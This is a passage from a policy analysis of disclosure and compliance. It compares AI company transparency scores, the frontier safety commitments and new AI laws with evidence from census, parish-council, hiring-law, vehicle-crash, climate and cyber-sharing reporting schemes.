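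Companies that sell mainly to businesses may also disclose more. The four in this group (AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM and Writer) averaged 68 points, while the other nine averaged about 29. A business that builds on a model takes on some of its risks and may want to know more about it than a casual user. All four wrote their own reports, which inflates the gap, but their average was still well above that of Google, Meta and OpenAI, which also wrote their own and averaged 36. Amazon, however, scored only 39. The comparison leaves out any business-focused companies that declined to take part, including the one that thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for it.

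Company size again predicts little about disclosure. Wan and colleagues report that established technology firms did somewhat better than start-ups, but the scores they give for individual companies average 41 for the six established firms and 40 for the seven start-ups.

Frontier Model Forum members scored highest on the White House scorecard but finished in the middle of this one. IBM scored only 53% on the White House commitments but finished far ahead of every Forum member here. The two studies measure different kinds of disclosure. Forum members often publish detailed policies on safety and acceptable use, but they guard information about their training data and computing power, which could help competitors or expose the companies to copyright claims. A company's record on one kind of disclosure therefore doesn't reliably predict its record on another.

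### Who answers outside requests

Some requests get a much better response than others:

| Requester | Date | Companies asked | Companies answering | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Technology Review | 2024 | 7 | 6 | 86% |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | 2024 | 19 | 14 | 74% |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | 2025 | 23 | 7 | 30% |
| AI Safety Index | 2025 | 8 | 5 | 63% |
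| AI Safety Index | 2026 | 9 | 5 | 56% |

An "answer" means something different in each row. MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories of the White House commitments what they had done in the year since signing, and all but Inflection replied, though Wang and colleagues describe the replies as brief. A report for the Transparency Index takes much more work. The 30% figure leaves out Anthropic and DeepSeek, which wrote no reports in 2025 but discussed their draft scores with the researchers.

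The lists of companies differ too, but all nine companies in the 2026 safety index had received a request from the Transparency Index a year earlier. The three that wrote a report for the Transparency Index (Google, Meta and OpenAI) also answered the safety questionnaire. Anthropic and Z.ai answered only the questionnaire, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI answered neither request.

This pattern would make sense if companies differ in their general willingness to answer and the Transparency Index takes more work to answer. The Index has 100 indicators, while the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire has 34 optional questions. The two requests were a year apart, so some companies may just have changed their minds. Still, the same four companies were missing both times, even though the Institute's questionnaire was lighter.

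### The Seoul and Hiroshima commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. These frameworks explain how a company will identify severe risks and what it will do about them. A promise to publish a specific document is easier to check than a promise to protect children.

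The 2026 safety index covers seven of the 16 signatories, with evidence up to June 2026. By then Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had published frameworks, though some may have missed the deadline. Z.ai had not published one, so it must have missed the deadline. The institute advised Mistral to publish a full framework, which suggests that Mistral had not kept its promise either. The index does not cover the other nine signatories, which include Amazon, IBM and Samsung.

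Five out of seven is better than most of the requests in the table achieved. Alibaba and DeepSeek, the two companies in the index that did not sign, had no published frameworks. Signing may have pushed companies to publish, but those that already intended to publish also had the least reason not to sign. The law may also have contributed. The institute notes that the five companies published or updated their frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, and both California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice cover this kind of document.

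A company can publish a framework on time and still keep a lot of discretion over what it does. The institute found that some frameworks lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decisions. A voluntary commitment to publish a framework also doesn't prevent a company from rewriting it later. The institute found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had weakened or dropped pledges to unilaterally pause development if their models approached dangerous limits.

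Compliance with the Hiroshima code of conduct is harder to express as a rate. Companies did not sign the code's 11 commitments the way they signed the White House commitments, so there is no fixed list of companies that ought to file a report under the OECD's framework. A count of the reports would show how many companies chose to file, but not how many had promised to and didn't. The safety index does give companies a reason to take part, because its reviewers consider Hiroshima reporting as one of their indicators.

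### Publication and conduct

A company with a low score can object that these studies measure what it publishes, not what it does. This objection is strong against the White House study because seven of the eight commitments did not require companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have kept commitments without leaving public evidence. For example, a company might share warnings with a government in confidence, or need the government's permission to disclose them.

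Later evidence on weight security supports the objection. In the 2025 Transparency Index, eight of 13 companies described how they protect their model weights from theft. Wan and colleagues say the index led some companies to disclose this for the first time. The index used a single indicator for weight security and covered a different set of companies, so its results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. But at least some companies evidently had security measures they had never described in public.

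Researchers can also miss what companies have already published. For the six companies that did not write reports in 2025, the team ran an AI agent alongside its own search. The agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, though it also returned irrelevant material that an expert had to remove. When companies saw their draft scores, their corrections and additions raised those scores by about ten points on average. A zero is therefore stronger evidence of nondisclosure when the company has had a chance to contest it.

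The objection fails when a company promised to publish. A company that agreed to report its safety evaluations and published none has broken its word, however good the evaluations were, and so has a Seoul signatory that hasn't published a framework. The objection also fails for bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report flaws, because they work only if outsiders know about them. Eight of the 16 White House signatories scored zero on that commitment.

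The objection also doesn't apply to the Transparency Index, which is designed to measure what the public can learn. Companies gave other reasons for not disclosing information there. Anthropic told the researchers that the information was proprietary on 27 of the 100 indicators. Google argued that figures for computing power could help competitors and attackers work out how it builds its models. These may be good reasons for secrecy, but by giving them the companies confirm that the public doesn't have the information.

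Publication can also make conduct look better than it is. All 16 White House signatories earned a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. The researchers found no evidence that companies shared non-public information with the government through it. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme as proof that it had kept its promise to reward people who report flaws, but it earned no point because it didn't say whether the programme covered its AI systems. An evaluator working inside Salesforce could quickly find out.

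## What do a legal duty and its enforcement add?

A law can make silence more expensive, but how much more depends on whether anyone is likely to notice the silence and punish it. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, modelled people who have done something harmful and can either report it to the authorities or keep quiet. In its simplest form, their condition for reporting is:

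**cost of reporting < chance of getting caught × penalty**

Suppose a company knows that one of its AI systems has harmed customers. If the regulator has a 10% chance of finding out, and the penalty is $10 million, then silence costs the company $1 million on average. It will report only if reporting costs less than that. If the regulator loses most of its inspectors and the chance falls to 1%, the penalty would have to rise to $100 million to give the company the same incentive to report.

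Kaplow and Shavell point out that self-reporting saves enforcement resources, because the authorities don't have to detect people who come forward. It also replaces an uncertain penalty with a certain one. A company that dislikes risk might therefore report even if doing so costs slightly more than $1 million.

Reporting can take staff time and expose an AI company to embarrassment and lawsuits, as well as any official penalty. The condition also assumes that the company already knows the damaging fact, but a company might prefer not to find out. And it leaves out people who answer just because the law requires it. Researchers can look for this group by telling some people that they have to answer, without making punishment more likely.

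### Telling people they have to answer

Worthy, John and Vannoni, in *Transparency at the Parish Pump*, ran an experiment on England's parish and town councils, the lowest tier of local government. In June 2015 they emailed 4,312 councils, asking each to send them an organisation chart and to publish it. The chart could be as simple as a list of councillors and their roles. They sent a random half of the councils a request under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives public bodies 20 working days to reply. They sent the other half an informal request that said it was not a freedom-of-information request.

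| Response | Informal request | Legal request |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 90.8% | 79.7% |
| Reply without useful information | 4.6% | 8.4% |
| Link or background information | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| Sent the chart | 2.8% | 7.8% |
| Sent the chart and made it public | 0.3% | 1.6% |

The legal request more than doubled the response rate, from 9.2% to 20.4%. But almost four in five of the councils sent this request did not respond, although they had a legal duty to do so. Some of the emails may have gone to dead addresses or junk folders. Most parish clerks work part-time, and the researchers sent no reminders. The effect of the legal request did not clearly vary with a council's size or previous openness.

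The experiment may slightly exaggerate the effect of a legal duty. Under British law, a request for information doesn't have to mention the Act, so an ordinary polite email can count as a legal request. To create a contrast, Worthy and colleagues had to tell the second group that the Act did not apply, which may have made those emails unusually easy to ignore. Still, nobody threatened the first group with a fine. People can appeal to an independent body if a council refuses, but a clerk had little reason to expect trouble for not sending an organisation chart.

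In March and April 2003, the US Census Bureau saw a bigger effect when it tested a voluntary version of the American Community Survey, which is normally compulsory. *Meeting 21st Century Demographic Data Needs* (Griffin, Raglin and colleagues, 2003) reports that 57.3% of the households contacted returned the form by post when they received the usual compulsory version, compared with 38.8% when the letter called the survey voluntary.

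Whether the survey was compulsory mattered much more than the exact wording of the letters. Pew Research Center reports response rates of 59.2% and 57.3% for the two compulsory versions, and 38.8% and 34.8% for the two voluntary ones. The version that stated more directly that people could refuse had the lowest rate. US law allows a fine for refusing to answer, but prosecutions are almost unheard of, so the gap is probably due more to the word "mandatory" than to any realistic fear of punishment.

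The Bureau then telephoned and visited households that had not replied. The final response rate was about 93% for the voluntary survey, compared with nearly 98% for the compulsory one a year earlier. The follow-up made up for most of the effect of removing the legal duty, but it was expensive, as a personal visit cost about ten times as much as collecting an answer by post or telephone. Griffin and colleagues estimated that a voluntary survey of the same reliability would cost $214 million a year instead of $155 million.

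The U.S. Census Bureau's *Comparison of the American Community Survey Voluntary Versus Mandatory Estimates* cautions that the test was not a randomised experiment. This matters most for the comparison of final response rates between 2002 and 2003. The postal comparison is stronger because the Bureau spread the different letters systematically across a single sample in the same two months.

Canada made a similar change nationwide. In its 2006 census, one household in five received a compulsory long form, and about 94% responded. In 2010 the government decided to replace the form with a voluntary survey. The response rate in 2011 was 69%, according to testimony by Wayne Smith of Statistics Canada on openparliament.ca. A later government made the long form compulsory again, and the 2016 response rate was 97.8%, HuffPost Canada (2016) reported.

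A general loss of interest in official surveys is unlikely to explain the fall in 2011, because the short census form stayed compulsory that year and about 98% of households still completed it. *Evaluating Data Quality in a Large Voluntary Survey* (Post, 2013) gives a weighted response rate of 77%, which makes the fall smaller. Statistics Canada had concentrated its follow-up on a sample of the households that hadn't replied, and the weighted rate treats that sample as representative of all of them.

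Statistics Canada also sent the voluntary survey to one household in three instead of one in five. As Smith said in other testimony on openparliament.ca, more people responded in 2011 than in 2006. But a larger sample doesn't correct for some kinds of people being less likely to respond. Post matched non-respondents to their answers in the 2006 census and found that the survey overestimated the number of people born in the Philippines by about 8%. The errors for the other four most common birthplaces were below 2%. Statistics Canada withheld the results for many small municipalities, most of them rural, where low response had made the data unreliable.

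Someone surveying frontier AI companies can't make up for refusals in this way, because there are no extra companies to ask. Companies also risk more by disclosing than households or parish councils do. Publishing an organisation chart does a parish council no harm, and the Census Bureau keeps households' answers confidential, but a company that publishes evidence of discrimination may be taken to court.

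### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires public disclosures that could lead to lawsuits, but its enforcement is weak. Since July 2023 it has applied to employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three main duties. Employers must have an independent auditor test the tool every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. They must also post a summary of the results on a website and notify candidates.

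In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for these disclosures as if they were applying for jobs. Of the 391 employers they checked, 18 (5%) had posted an audit and 13 (3%) had posted a notice. The students searched about five months after the law took effect, so some employers may still have been looking for an auditor.

The other 95% had not necessarily broken the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human decisions. Two employers could run identical software and have different obligations because one says that its recruiters make the real decision. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for the result, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided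 that the law doesn't cover the tool it has, or is ignoring the law.

An employer also has good reason to stay silent, because federal law prohibits discriminatory hiring practices and a published audit could help a rejected candidate sue. Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported ratios above 0.8, the level below which US regulators usually begin to suspect discrimination. The tools may be that fair, but employers with worse results may have kept them private, stopped using the tool or decided that the law didn't apply. An employer can also avoid having a damaging result to hide by never commissioning an audit.

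The city did little to change this calculation. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 a day, but the law relied on complaints and gave the enforcing agency no power to investigate on its own initiative, according to Wright and colleagues. They knew of no complaints when they published. Candidates are unlikely to complain about a tool if nobody has told them it exists.

The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, later audited the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NYC State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). His auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city agency had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). According to 100 Percent Bronx (2025), a local blog that reposted the Comptroller's summary, the agency had particular trouble identifying non-compliance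 when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

These figures allow a rough calculation. The highest daily fine adds up to $547,500 over a year. If all 17 instances were real violations and the city caught one, the chance of getting caught was about 6%, and the expected penalty was roughly $32,000 a year. Even this is too high for most employers, because the city has to look at a company before it can catch it. A single discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. (The law doesn't say whether fines apply per tool, per candidate or per job advert, so an employer with many adverts might face a larger bill.)

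*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) reported that some employers had stopped using automated hiring tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. This makes the number of audits harder to interpret, because a careful employer that drops its tool publishes no audit, just like one that ignores the law. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) tried to collect every public audit and had found only 44 reports by early November 2024.

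### Crash reports from automated vehicles

Rules for automated vehicles in the United States began as a request. From 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, invited developers of self-driving systems to publish a "voluntary safety self-assessment" describing how they handled 12 safety topics. It could not compel them to do so and did not approve the documents. By late 2019 only 16 developers had submitted one, although dozens were testing vehicles. The National Transportation Safety Board reported that count after investigating a fatal crash involving an Uber test car in Arizona, and recommended that NHTSA make the assessments compulsory.

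NHTSA instead made crash reports compulsory. Its Standing General Order of June 2021 named 108 manufacturers and operators and told them to report certain crashes that happened while an automated system was on or within 30 seconds after it was turned off. They had one day to report the most serious crashes. Companies with self-driving vehicles also had to file every month, if only to confirm that they had nothing new to report. A missing monthly report therefore could not mean that a company had nothing new to report. That ambiguity had made missing US AI inventories hard to interpret.

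The first data, published in June 2022, covered less than a year and included 130 crashes involving self-driving systems and 392 involving driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot. NHTSA had never had a national record of this kind. Comparing these reports with the self-assessments doesn't isolate the effect of a legal duty, because NHTSA asked for different information in each case. A company can describe its own safety culture favorably, but a crash is harder to misrepresent because it often leaves evidence such as a police report, a damaged car and a witness.

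The order carried fines of up to about $23,000 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $115 million for a related series of violations, and NHTSA has enforced it. In October 2023 a self-driving car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million in September 2024, and later paid a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. In August 2025 NHTSA began an inquiry into why Tesla had reported many crashes months late.

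An amendment that took effect in June 2025 made NHTSA's order less demanding. Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes and no longer have to report some minor ones, so a drop in reports after that date would not prove that the vehicles had become safer or the companies less honest.

### Industry promises and government inspectors

Outsiders can often see a crash, but most AI safety practices are internal, as pollution controls are. Research on factories gives some idea of how companies treat promises about such practices. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) studied Responsible Care, a programme of environmental and safety principles that the main US chemical industry association created after the Bhopal disaster. The association had no effective penalty for members that fell short. King and Lenox found that members improved their environmental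 performance more slowly than comparable companies outside the programme.

Responsible Care may have attracted companies that wanted its good name more than its obligations. King and Lenox could check the members' record only because a federal law already required factories to report their toxic emissions, whether or not they had joined. The factories reported these figures themselves, but members and nonmembers had to follow the same rules. Wang and colleagues had no such data for the White House's AI commitments, so they had to rely on what the companies chose to publish.

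In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel studied US industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act, some of which had committed to police their own compliance. Those that had were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to follow through if they had committed under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor compliance record.

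*Coerced Confessions* (2008), an earlier paper by the same researchers, deals more directly with disclosure and found that sites were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them. This fits Kaplow and Shavell's condition, because a recent inspection makes getting caught seem more likely. But regulators don't choose sites at random, and a site that attracts inspectors may also have more violations to report.

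### California, New York and the European Union

Lawmakers have now turned several voluntary promises by frontier AI companies into legal duties. The main incident rules and penalties are:

| Rules | In force | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
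| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and explain any important change to their framework within 30 days. The law prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It also requires developers to summarize for the state the risks from models they use internally. Outside surveys rarely yield much information about these risks.

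The five American-owned companies in the 2026 safety index had all published frameworks in some form before California passed SB 53, so the law can't be the reason those frameworks exist. It adds a legal consequence for ignoring them. A company can still make its framework less demanding, so long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

The incident channels are narrow. California's covers events such as deaths or injuries that result from stolen model weights or loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. It doesn't cover a chatbot that gives a customer bad legal advice. Reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records requests, but the office must publish anonymised summaries every year, starting in January 2027.

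Confidentiality reduces the harm a company risks by reporting, and under Kaplow and Shavell's condition this may matter more than the fine. With a 10% chance of getting caught, a $1 million penalty has an expected cost of $100,000. The full penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it. A company that feared a scandal would rarely admit to an incident publicly to avoid that penalty, but it might do so privately. However, confidentiality also prevents rivals, researchers and former employees from checking the report.

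The European rules combine a binding law with a voluntary code. The AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties, and a company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. No Chinese company was on the first list of signatories.

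Five of the nine companies in the safety index therefore signed at least the safety chapter, including Mistral and xAI, which answered neither the safety questionnaire nor the Transparency Index's 2025 request. Both companies can evidently take part in a disclosure scheme when a law backs it. But signatories send their detailed model reports to the European Commission's AI Office and publish summaries only where necessary, so signing may give the regulator a lot of information but the public very little.

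There has been little time for enforcement. New York's law hasn't taken effect, and the Commission gained the power to fine these companies only in August 2026. In California, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. The group could make the allegation because the framework was public, but only California's attorney general can bring a case under the law.

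### Are compelled answers less informative?

A common objection to compulsory disclosure is that it replaces candid answers with the shortest text a lawyer will approve. Some evidence supports this, such as the gaps in US inventory entries for high-impact systems and the energy department's plan, which read only "None". Tesla has asked NHTSA to withhold the written descriptions in its crash reports as confidential business information, while Waymo lets the public read many of its descriptions.

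The experiments, however, suggest that compulsion does not make responses less complete. In England, 46% of the councils that replied to a legal request supplied the chart itself, compared with 34% of those that replied to an informal one. Councils that received a legal request were also about five times as likely to publish the chart, which the Act did not require, though this comparison rests on roughly 34 councils against seven. In the American census test, participants answered over 94% of the required questions whether the survey was compulsory or voluntary. If compulsion had mainly added grudging respondents, the compulsory survey should have had more unanswered questions.

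However, nobody in those experiments had much to hide. The objection is probably right about facts that could lead to a lawsuit or a fine, such as a biased hiring tool, but mostly wrong about routine facts. Compulsion also has to be compared with what people would have learned without it. The Dutch Court of Audit, which has legal powers, got a reply from every organisation it asked, and even a short reply gives an auditor something to check.

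Lawmakers can make a minimal answer more useful by asking for specific facts that are hard to word evasively. NHTSA's order asks for the date and place of a crash, the vehicle involved and the severity of any injuries, so even a heavily redacted report shows that a crash took place. SB 53, by contrast, lets each developer write its own framework and set its own thresholds, so a company's lawyers can limit what the company commits to before there is any incident to report.

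## Do money and staff raise the response?

A penalty for not responding works only if the organisation is able to respond. A town clerk who doesn't know what software the housing office uses can't list it, however large the fine. A government could solve that problem by paying for the work, but the money would do little if the organisation didn't want to respond. Political scientists had much the same argument in the 1990s about whether compliance with treaties depends on ability or willingness.

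### Unable or unwilling

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argued that countries seldom break treaties deliberately. They thought the usual causes were unclear wording, a lack of capacity, and the time that large social and economic changes take. Their evidence on capacity includes the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, which requires members to report their annual consumption of the chemicals known as CFCs. Four years after countries signed it, only about half the members had fully complied with the reporting requirement. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that couldn't report without technical help.

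Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that compliance looks good mainly because most treaties require little more of governments than they would have done anyway. Where treaties required more, the authors found violations that a lack of capacity couldn't explain. For instance, the developed countries that often broke fishing agreements could have monitored catches, despite the expense, if they had wanted to. By contrast, oil tanker owners installed costly anti-pollution equipment once ports could detain ships that lacked the right certificate. Detention cost an operator about $20,000 a day.

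If organisations don't answer because they lack the money or staff, funding should raise the response most among small and poor ones, and rich ones should already be answering. If they are unwilling to answer, rich organisations should answer about as rarely as poor ones, and funding might bring in more harmless facts but few embarrassing ones.

Both explanations can apply to the same organisation. In Kaplow and Shavell's condition, the cost of reporting includes staff time as well as any harm that follows from disclosure. Suppose a council needs $5,000 of staff time to describe an algorithm that flags benefit fraud, and expects the description to lead to $200,000 in legal claims. A $5,000 grant covers only a small part of that cost. If the algorithm only plans routes for rubbish trucks, and the council expects no legal claims, the same grant covers the full cost.

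### What an AI inventory costs

Lawrence and colleagues lean towards the capacity explanation for US agencies because they think the agencies lack expertise, committed leadership and staff. They could verify the implementation of fewer than 40% of the 45 requirements in two executive orders and a statute on AI. Many of these requirements didn't involve revealing embarrassing systems, so a wish for secrecy is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall. But more money may not quickly fix a shortage of experts. Lawrence and colleagues cite an estimate that less than 2% of new machine learning PhDs went into government in 2020.

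An inventory takes a lot of work, though most of it doesn't need a PhD. Officials have to find the systems, ask vendors what the software does, decide which entries meet the definition, get legal approval, publish the list and keep it up to date. Classification can be slow even for specialists. Lawrence and colleagues note that the earlier survey of federal agencies needed a large team to decide, among other things, whether each use counted as machine learning.

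The following hours are invented, but they show how the costs behave. Assume that an hour of staff time costs $80. Some of the work takes the same time however many systems a body has, and the rest grows with each system:

| Task | Fixed hours | Extra hours per system |
|---|---|---|
| Finding systems | 40 | 1 |
| Asking vendors | 0 | 3 |
| Classifying | 8 | 2 |
| Legal review | 16 | 2 |
| Publishing | 8 | 1 |
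| Updating | 8 | 1 |
| **Total** | **80** | **10** |

A small body with two systems needs 100 hours, which costs $8,000, or $4,000 per system. A large body with 200 systems needs 2,080 hours, about a year's work for one person, which costs $166,400, or $832 per system. The large body has more offices to search, but even if its fixed search time were ten times as long, the cost would rise to $976 per system, less than a quarter of what the small body pays.

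Even a body with no AI would have to spend about 48 hours, at a cost of $3,840, searching and learning the definitions before it could honestly report that it has none. An official with no budget for this may guess that the answer is none, or not reply.

At these prices, paying the 90 small US agencies that published nothing in 2022 would cost only $720,000, even if each had two systems. This might raise the response rate a lot, but small agencies have few systems, so paying large departments to search more of their offices would probably reveal more systems.

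### Paying countries to report on climate change

Climate reporting is one area where funding has varied. The Paris Agreement requires countries to report on their emissions and progress towards their climate goals. The first of these "biennial transparency reports" were due by 31 December 2024, although the least developed countries and small island states could report at their discretion, according to the UN's climate secretariat (UNFCCC, 2025).

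The Global Environment Facility, an international fund, helps developing countries pay for the reports. GEF (2024) states that 106 countries had obtained support for their first report by the end of October 2024. Some had also obtained support for later reports, bringing the total to $102.2 million for 150 reports, or about $680,000 each.

Many funded countries still missed the deadline. Three weeks after it, 90 parties to the agreement had reported, 57 of them developing countries, according to UN Climate Change's *90 Parties Submit First Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025). The announcement doesn't show how many of the 57 had received money, but even if all of them had, at least 49 of the 106 funded countries had not reported. By June 2025, 67 developing countries had reported, according to Global Issues' *How Many Developing Countries Are Forging Paths to Climate Accountability at SB62*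 (2025), so at least 39 funded countries still had not.

Some of those countries could probably report when they liked. Others may have received the money too late. GEF noted that the number of countries obtaining support rose considerably during 2024, and a country that gets its grant a few months before the deadline has little time to collect national emissions data. Approved grants are also not always paid out. GEF (2024) lists $500,000 for an earlier Afghan report, but none of it had reached the project, which had been on hold since 2022 because of political conditions.

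Developing countries gave similar explanations in an earlier reporting round. According to IDDRI, a French policy institute, they complained that funding had arrived too late, bureaucracy had caused delays and national institutions took time to build. Every developed country had met its own deadline in January 2014.

Developed countries also did better in the new round, although they received none of this money. They filed 33 of the first 90 reports. Just over 40 developed countries are in the agreement, so about three-quarters of them had reported, compared with fewer than 40% of the roughly 150 developing countries. This fits the capacity explanation, but developed countries have also had decades of practice at filing yearly emissions inventories. About ten of them had not reported, probably not for lack of money.

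None of this shows what would have happened without the fund. Researchers could test its effect better by comparing funded and unfunded countries with similar incomes. They could start with the tables on approved funding that accompany UNFCCC's *Report of the Global Environment Facility to the Conference of the Parties* (2025), and match them to the dates on which countries reported. Even a large difference between the two groups could be misleading, because a government that applies for a grant to write a report is probably more eager to write one.

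A grant can also produce a report without making a country better at reporting. IDDRI says many developing countries used to hire outside consultants to write their climate reports. A ministry that does this may need just as much money the next time. The fund therefore runs a separate programme to build countries' own reporting systems. By October 2025, the programme had reached 98 countries and $188 million (GEF, 2025). If it has worked, more of the countries it helped should submit their second transparency reports on time, by the end of December 2026.

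### Small payments in surveys

Survey researchers have better evidence on money because they can assign payments at random. Allan Church's *Estimating the Effect of Incentives on Mail Survey Response Rates* (1993) combined 38 studies. Money enclosed with the questionnaire raised the response rate by an average of 19 percentage points, while money promised for completing it had no clear effect.

James and Bolstein found a similar pattern among the owners of small construction firms in *Large Monetary Incentives and Their Effect on Mail Survey Response Rates* (1992). Without a payment, 52% responded. A dollar in the envelope raised this to 64%, but a promise of $50 raised it only to 57%.

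A dollar is too little to pay for a builder's time, so it probably works as a small gift that makes people feel they should do something in return. A grant to a government department is unlikely to have that effect on the official who fills in the form. These experiments show that money can change whether a person answers a short questionnaire, but not that paying for 100 hours of work would get the work done.

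### A free service that lost its users

The US government has paid for a system that receives information, but not for the work of supplying it. Automated Indicator Sharing, which began in 2016, lets companies and public bodies exchange technical details of cyberattacks in real time. Joining is free and voluntary. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs the service at an average cost of about $1 million a month, according to *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a review by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general.

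Participation grew for four years and then collapsed:

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | 104 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 252 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 |

In a 2024 report, the inspector general put much of the blame on poor outreach. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report* says that CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping participants and stopped promoting the service in May 2022 without explanation. One major organisation learned of the service only through its own research. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* adds that CISA had inaccurate contact information for participants.

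But the pause in promotion can't be the main cause, because participation had already halved by 2021. Weak recruitment also doesn't explain why so many existing participants left.

CISA officials told the inspector general that federal agencies had no dedicated funding to carry out the recommendations on information sharing, and that some lacked the staff and tools. The White House had told agencies in a memo to take part and find the resources themselves. But the officials said that agencies were also reluctant to share data about their own incidents and that some would share only with other federal bodies.

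Companies have more to fear from sharing. Some believe that working with law enforcement could damage their business or attract regulators, according to IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025). The 2015 law behind the service protects companies from liability when they share information in the approved way. DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend this protection to 2035. A stopgap measure keeps the protection in force only until 11 December 2026. Their campaign suggests that they see lawsuits as a serious risk of sharing, and a grant for staff time wouldn't remove that risk.

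The number of participants is also a poor guide to how much they share, because one organisation can account for most of the total. Between 2020 and 2022 the number of shared indicators fell by 93%, largely because one federal agency left over security concerns. In 2024 it rose about tenfold, to more than 10 million, mainly because one company had joined. That company supplied more than 80% of the year's indicators. The 2024 total was close to the 12 million shared in 2020, with about a third as many participants.

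The inspector general's own request for information also drew few replies. The office asked 135 participants what they thought of the service, and ten replied. None of the 25 federal bodies on the list responded.

### Money, help and a named person

Someone who wants more answers can pay respondents or make the work easier. Templates, training and reminders mostly reduce fixed costs, so they help small bodies most. If a good template and a standard legal opinion cut the fixed hours in the invented example from 80 to 30, the small body's bill would fall from $8,000 to $4,000, while the large body's would fall by only 2%. A large body would benefit more from a central team that questioned each vendor once and shared the answers with every agency that uses the product.

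Some of the better results coincided with practical help, including the rise in Britain's algorithm records, though Britain also introduced a mandate at that time. In climate reporting, specialists helped 46 countries with their first transparency reports and reviewed 27 drafts, according to UNEP Copenhagen Climate Centre's *CBIT-GSP supports 46 countries in first Biennial Transparency Report submissions*. Reviewing a draft can improve a report and make it more likely to be submitted. Requesters also need money to do their own part. The US aviation regulator, for example, funds a confidential incident-reporting scheme but doesn't pay the pilots who use it.

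Organisations also need someone whose job is to answer these requests, as the US energy department's first inventory suggested. Naming a person costs almost nothing, but that person needs time to do the work. The large body in the example would need someone to work on the inventory all year, which an official who already has a full-time job can't do.

Since 2024, the White House has required major agencies to appoint a chief AI officer. More agencies now report AI uses, but too much else has changed to say how much the appointments mattered.

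No study has isolated the effect of funding on responses to an AI disclosure request. A government could test this fairly easily by randomly assigning public bodies to receive a grant, practical help, both or neither. If 20% of bodies normally answered and a grant doubled that, about 80 bodies in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The Netherlands has 342 municipalities, which is barely enough for all four groups. The researchers would also need to check what the answers left out, because a grant might produce more replies without making anyone more willing to list a controversial system.

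### Rich companies that disclose little

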